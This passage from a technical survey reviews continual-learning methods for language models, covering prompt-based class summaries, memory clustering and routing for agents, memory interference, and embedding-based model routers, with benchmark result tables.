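*Continual Learning Using Only Large Language Model Prompting* (Qiu, Ke and Liu, 2024) applied this idea to text classification. Its method, CIS, learns two new classes at a time. It shows the model a few examples of a class, asks for a summary of at most three sentences and then discards the examples. For the class "min_payment", the summary describes customers who want to know the minimum they must pay on bills such as truck payments, power bills and credit cards. If more examples arrive later, the model rewrites the summary within the same limit.

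The summaries of all classes may not fit in one input, so CIS classifies a text in two steps. It first splits the summaries into groups and prompts the model for a confidence score for each class in a group. It then puts the five highest-scoring classes into one prompt, has the model score them again and picks the class with the highest score.

Rewriting can lose information, because three sentences have to cover both the old examples and the new ones. Qiu and colleagues call this prompt-based forgetting. They measured it by giving the model either all seven examples of a class at once or three at first and four later. These are final accuracies with Llama-3.1-8B:

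| Dataset | Class names only | CIS, 3 examples then 4 | CIS, 7 at once | Every example in one prompt | VAG, trained on all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking requests, 77 classes | 50.22 | 78.75 | 79.93 | 87.92 | 55.19 |
| CLINC requests, 80 classes | 80.67 | 91.51 | 92.14 | 95.10 | 80.68 |
| DBPedia articles, 14 classes | 93.36 | 92.07 | 92.95 | 90.50 | 56.58 |
| Reuters news, 14 classes | – | 83.97 | 84.97 | 77.82 | 58.71 |

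Splitting the examples lowered the score by about a point, which is within the variation between runs. But the test was easy, since each summary had to incorporate only four late examples.

VAG is the strongest of the weight-training methods in the comparison. It fine-tunes BART, an older and smaller model, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison somewhat unfair. The class names alone are a more informative baseline. The summaries added 28 points to them on banking requests but nothing on DBPedia, where Llama could already tell an "athlete" from a "village". (The published names-only score for Reuters is identical to the score of joint fine-tuning, down to the margin of error. It is probably a copying mistake, so the table omits it.)

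### When every summary shares one prompt

In a companion paper, *In-context Continual Learning Assisted by an External Continual Learner*, Momeni, Mazumder and colleagues (2024) tested giving the model the summaries of all classes at once. Their system, InCA, instead selects a few summaries first. The language model lists tags for the input text, such as "paycheck deposit", and a small encoder turns each tag into a vector. InCA then finds the nearest classes by Mahalanobis distance, much as EPI does, and puts only their summaries into the final prompt, never needing more than three.

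| Model | Banking: nearest classes only | Banking: all summaries | DBPedia: nearest classes only | DBPedia: all summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 84.90 | 65.90 | 84.20 | 65.30 |
| Llama3-8B | 84.30 | 77.80 | 87.60 | 72.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86.15 | 83.52 | 91.63 | 79.64 |

Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 12 points lower when it had to read all 70 DBPedia summaries, even though they take up at most 18,000 tokens and the model can read two million. This suggests that irrelevant summaries interfere with relevant ones, though some of InCA's advantage may come from the distances themselves, which provide additional evidence about the class.

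Momeni and colleagues also ran L2P, with its trained prompt pool, on Mistral-7B. L2P scored 25.78 on banking and 42.84 on DBPedia, close to the 27.77 and 39.02 from sequential fine-tuning. InCA did far better, but it shares L2P's closed-world assumption.

### Whole histories as memory

A language model agent that takes many steps and uses tools can learn from more than labelled examples. Its memory can hold the full text of earlier runs, including the problem, the agent's actions and the feedback. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) has six tasks in which such a memory should help. In one, the agent answers forty questions about a database with obscure column names, so what it learns from the first questions can save it work on the later ones.

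Gain is the reward with memory minus the reward of the same system without it, as a share of the possible improvement. With each task run separately, the highest gain came from the simplest approach, which keeps the whole history in the input. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4% this way and 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead. With GPT-5.4, the whole history gave 20.1%, about the same as a system that retrieves selected facts (20.2%) and well above one that maintains a playbook of lessons (8.6%).

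In practice, an agent may get a poker hand after a database question. Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), a group at Meta, tested this situation in *Routed Continual Learning*. They mixed 398 problems from seven sources into one stream:

- 120 poker hands against three opponents,
- 97 conversations with bank customers, from a different benchmark,
- 90 scans of a radio band,
- 40 database questions,
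- 20 estimates from population studies,
- 19 code repairs,
- 12 sales forecasts.

The order was random, except that problems from the same source kept their original sequence. Four models each went through the stream five times, in a different order each time.

### How the system handles one problem

Routed Continual Learning sorts past runs into clusters, each with its own memory. For every new problem, it works in four steps:

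1. A language model, the router, reads the problem, the required answer format and a short description of each cluster.
2. The router either names a cluster to reuse or creates a new one. For a new cluster, it picks a type of memory and writes a description of the future problems that should share it.
3. The system adds the chosen cluster's memory to the problem.
4. The agent solves the problem, and the system adds what it can learn from the run to that cluster only.

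The same language model serves as router and agent. The router gets no task labels or rewards and can't read the stored runs, so it depends on the descriptions it wrote earlier.

Routed Continual Learning uses five types of memory. One keeps the full history of past runs. Another, ReasoningBank, reduces each run to at most three short lessons and retrieves the lessons from the most similar past problem. The other three are statistical models, one each for repeated numerical outcomes, probabilities that fall over time, and objects that reappear in noisy measurements.

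### Creating a cluster in place of a distance threshold

Diana gives an input the fallback prompt when it lies outside the radius of every task's key. Routed Continual Learning uses written instructions instead of keys and radii. The router is told to reuse a cluster only if the description covers the same scope and the memory is "likely to help without conflict", and otherwise to create a new one. It can therefore always reject every existing cluster, but the decision depends on its judgement of a text instead of a number.

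Suppose there are two clusters, described as "questions about the product-review database" and "poker hands against opponent A", and a customer asks a bank to replace a lost card. Neither description fits the request, so the router creates a cluster for bank customers' requests and chooses ReasoningBank as the cluster's memory. The new cluster is empty, so the agent handles this request as it would without the system. The next banking request can use the cluster's lessons.

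An empty cluster serves the same purpose as Diana's fallback prompt. It leaves the agent with the original model, undamaged by training. But the agent then gets nothing from earlier tasks, whereas Diana's fallback prompts had at least some training on inputs in the same format. Unlike FiUni, this router decides from a single unanswered problem.

### Rewards and costs

Philip and colleagues scaled the rewards so that 0 is the published score of GPT-5.4 without memory and 1 is the maximum for the task. The banking conversations keep their own scale from 0 to 1, and all seven sources count equally. The last column comes from a version that assigned each problem to a fixed cluster and type of memory based on its true source.

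| Model | No memory | One shared history | Routed histories | Full system | Assignment by true task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | −0.055 | −0.030 | 0.211 | 0.213 | 0.284 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.130 | 0.168 | 0.387 | 0.464 | 0.478 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.060 | 0.092 | 0.209 | 0.243 | 0.312 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.178 | 0.169 | 0.340 | 0.401 | 0.408 |

Splitting the history into clusters produced most of the improvement, raising the reward by between 0.117 and 0.241 over one shared history. Choosing among five types of memory added 0.076 for GPT-5.6 Sol but 0.002 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Philip and colleagues selected those five types while developing the system on the six tasks of *Continual Learning Bench*, and each of the three statistical models suits one of those tasks. The gain from choosing among the types may therefore be smaller on other problems.

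The full system also cost 65% to 72% less to run than one shared history, because the agent reads a shorter input at each step. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a run through all 398 problems cost $456 with a shared history, $170 with routed histories and $126 with the full system. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the costs were $200, $91 and $61. Running without memory was still cheaper, at $89 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $40 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

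### Interference without a change in the weights

The shared history, which was the best memory for single tasks, barely helped on the mixed stream. Averaged across the four models, it achieved 1.5% of the possible improvement over no memory, compared with 22% for routed histories. Opus 4.7 gained from the shared history early in the stream and then lost part of the gain. Opus 5 did slightly worse with it than with no memory. The models' weights stayed the same throughout, so experience from one task can interfere with the use of experience from another even when no weights are overwritten.

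There are two possible reasons, and the experiment doesn't separate them. One is distraction, as with InCA's summaries. The other is displacement, because the system drops the oldest messages once a history exceeds 100,000 tokens. Each routed cluster had its own 100,000-token limit, while the shared history had one for the whole stream. Without memory, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models took in very roughly 25,000 to 32,000 new tokens per problem, so the shared history may have had room for only a few problems of average length. New tasks would then push out the records of old ones, which is also a kind of forgetting. Testing a shared history as large as all the clusters together would show how much of the loss is due to distraction.

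Other work on agents points to distraction and bad advice as real causes of failure. *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (2026) defines interference as a change in which memory the agent acts on, caused by relationships among the stored memories. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes eight memory updates that had passed a check on the tasks they came from. Six did harm when the agent retrieved them for every kind of task, but none did when it retrieved them only for their own kind. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), a study of coding agents, attributes some failures to memories that superficially resemble the new problem and lead the agent to wrong assumptions.

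Rewriting a shared memory makes forgetting worse. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compared an agent that merged its lessons from 15 tasks into a single store with one that started with an empty store for each task. The single store collected over-general lessons about five times as fast, because repeated rewriting removed the conditions under which a lesson applied. This is prompt-based forgetting over a longer sequence of tasks than Qiu and colleagues tested.

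However, a shared store doesn't always cause interference. *MemRL* (2026) combined the finished memories of two agents, one for operating-system tasks and one for databases. The operating-system score fell only from 0.788 to 0.784, and the database score stayed at 0.960. Philip and colleagues likewise found no consistent gain from splitting ReasoningBank into clusters, which raised the cost by 8% to 29%. They suggest this is because ReasoningBank already retrieves selectively, by similarity. Storing memories together therefore seems fairly harmless if the agent reads only the relevant ones and nothing merges them.

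### What the router's mistakes cost

The difference between the full system and assignment by true task estimates how much imperfect routing hurts performance. This difference was small for GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 and about five to nine times as large for the other two models. The estimate is rough because assigning by true task wasn't optimised and may not be the best assignment.

Philip and colleagues also compared the router's choices with that assignment. Each model made 35 sets of choices, one for each of the seven sources in each of the five runs:

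| Model | Expected type of memory | Expected clusters | Reward lost to routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 26 of 35 | 29 of 35 | 0.071 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 of 35 | 31 of 35 | 0.014 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27 of 35 | 32 of 35 | 0.069 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 0.008 |

Of the four models, the two that most often chose an unexpected type of memory lost the most reward, though four models are too few to prove the pattern. Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, usually chose ReasoningBank for code repairs and plain history for sales forecasts, and in both cases the full system did worse than routed histories.

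The clustering mistakes resemble those caused by a badly set radius. Gemini 3.7 Flash put all three poker opponents in one cluster in three of its five runs, much as a wide radius covers neighbouring tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol split the banking conversations into 23 to 27 clusters in four runs, and Opus 4.7 once spread the 97 conversations over 86 clusters, so almost every customer was served by an agent without memory. An engineer can adjust a radius directly, but here can only reword the instructions, and the effect may differ from model to model.

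All these mistakes concern how to divide a single source. Telling the sources apart was easy, since a poker hand and a sales forecast differ in wording, tools and answer format. Yi and colleagues criticized image-and-text benchmarks for the same reason. A stream of seven similar question-answering datasets, like Diana's, would be a harder test of a language model as a router.

The stream also contains no task that appears only once, so there is no unseen-task score. On a new kind of problem, the design should perform about as well as having no memory if the router classifies the problem as new. If the router reuses an unsuitable cluster instead, the result could be worse.

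### Nearest neighbours and unseen kinds of query

A router that compares vectors uses much less compute than a language model that reads descriptions. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) studied how such routers handle kinds of query missing from their training data. Their routers choose which language model should answer a query, not which prompt or memory to use, but like a key-query lookup they rely on the new input lying near something useful.

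The basic router turns a query into a vector with GTE, an encoder that places texts of similar meaning close together. It finds the 100 nearest training queries and averages each candidate model's past reward and cost on them. It then picks the model with the highest

$$\text{estimated reward} - \lambda \times \text{estimated cost}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much a dollar of cost counts. Torti and colleagues used two benchmarks: RouterBench, with 34,771 queries from seven datasets and 11 candidate models, and SPROUT, with 43,887 queries from six datasets and 13 models. They removed one dataset at a time from the router's training data and tested on it. The table shows reward minus penalised cost, averaged over 13 values of $\lambda$:

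| Method | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| The best single model for every query | 0.6618 | 0.7575 |
| Nearest neighbours, GTE vectors | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
| Weighted datasets, GTE vectors | 0.7006 | 0.7603 |
| Nearest neighbours, hidden states | 0.7007 | 0.7731 |
| Weighted datasets, hidden states | 0.7157 | 0.7767 |

On unseen datasets, the basic router did no better than sending every query to the same model. When a query's own dataset is in the training data, over 95% of its neighbours come from that dataset. When it isn't, about 80% come from a single other dataset. That dataset was the best predictor of the models' relative performance in only 7 of 91 comparisons on RouterBench and 21 of 78 on SPROUT.

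GTE's vectors reflect topic more than the kind of answer a query needs. For the school maths problems in GSM8K, which need worked solutions, most neighbours were multiple-choice exam questions. Suppose a strong model solves 90% of both kinds of question and costs $0.002 on an exam question but $0.01 on a worked solution, while a cheap model solves 60% and costs almost nothing (all figures invented). With $\lambda = 50$, the router uses the neighbours to estimate the strong model's value as 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so it picks that model. The strong model's true value is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, below the cheap model's 0.6.

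Torti and colleagues tried two remedies. The first trains a classifier to estimate how much a query resembles each training dataset, then averages the models' results on all the datasets, weighted by resemblance. Like SAPT's blend, it avoids relying on one match but can't reject them all. The second replaces GTE's vector with an internal state of the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which reads the query without answering it. On RouterBench, 99.9% of the neighbours then had the same answer format as the query (multiple-choice or free-form), up from 76.4% with GTE. On SPROUT, the share rose from 58.9% to 90.2%.

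Answer format explains only part of the improvement. Restricting GTE's neighbours to queries with the same format recovered 92% of the gain from hidden states on RouterBench but 27% on SPROUT. This supports Diana's choice to select a format prompt separately from the task prompt, but only indirectly, because Diana uses a different encoder and has to answer the query as well as route it.

The gains are also uneven. GSM8K accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the improvement that hidden states gave nearest neighbours on RouterBench, and the score fell by 0.035 on MuSR, a SPROUT dataset of reasoning stories. When cost didn't count ($\lambda = 0$), no router beat the best single model on unseen datasets. The remedies helped the routers save money on unfamiliar queries, but didn't help them find the queries that the best model would fail and another would solve.
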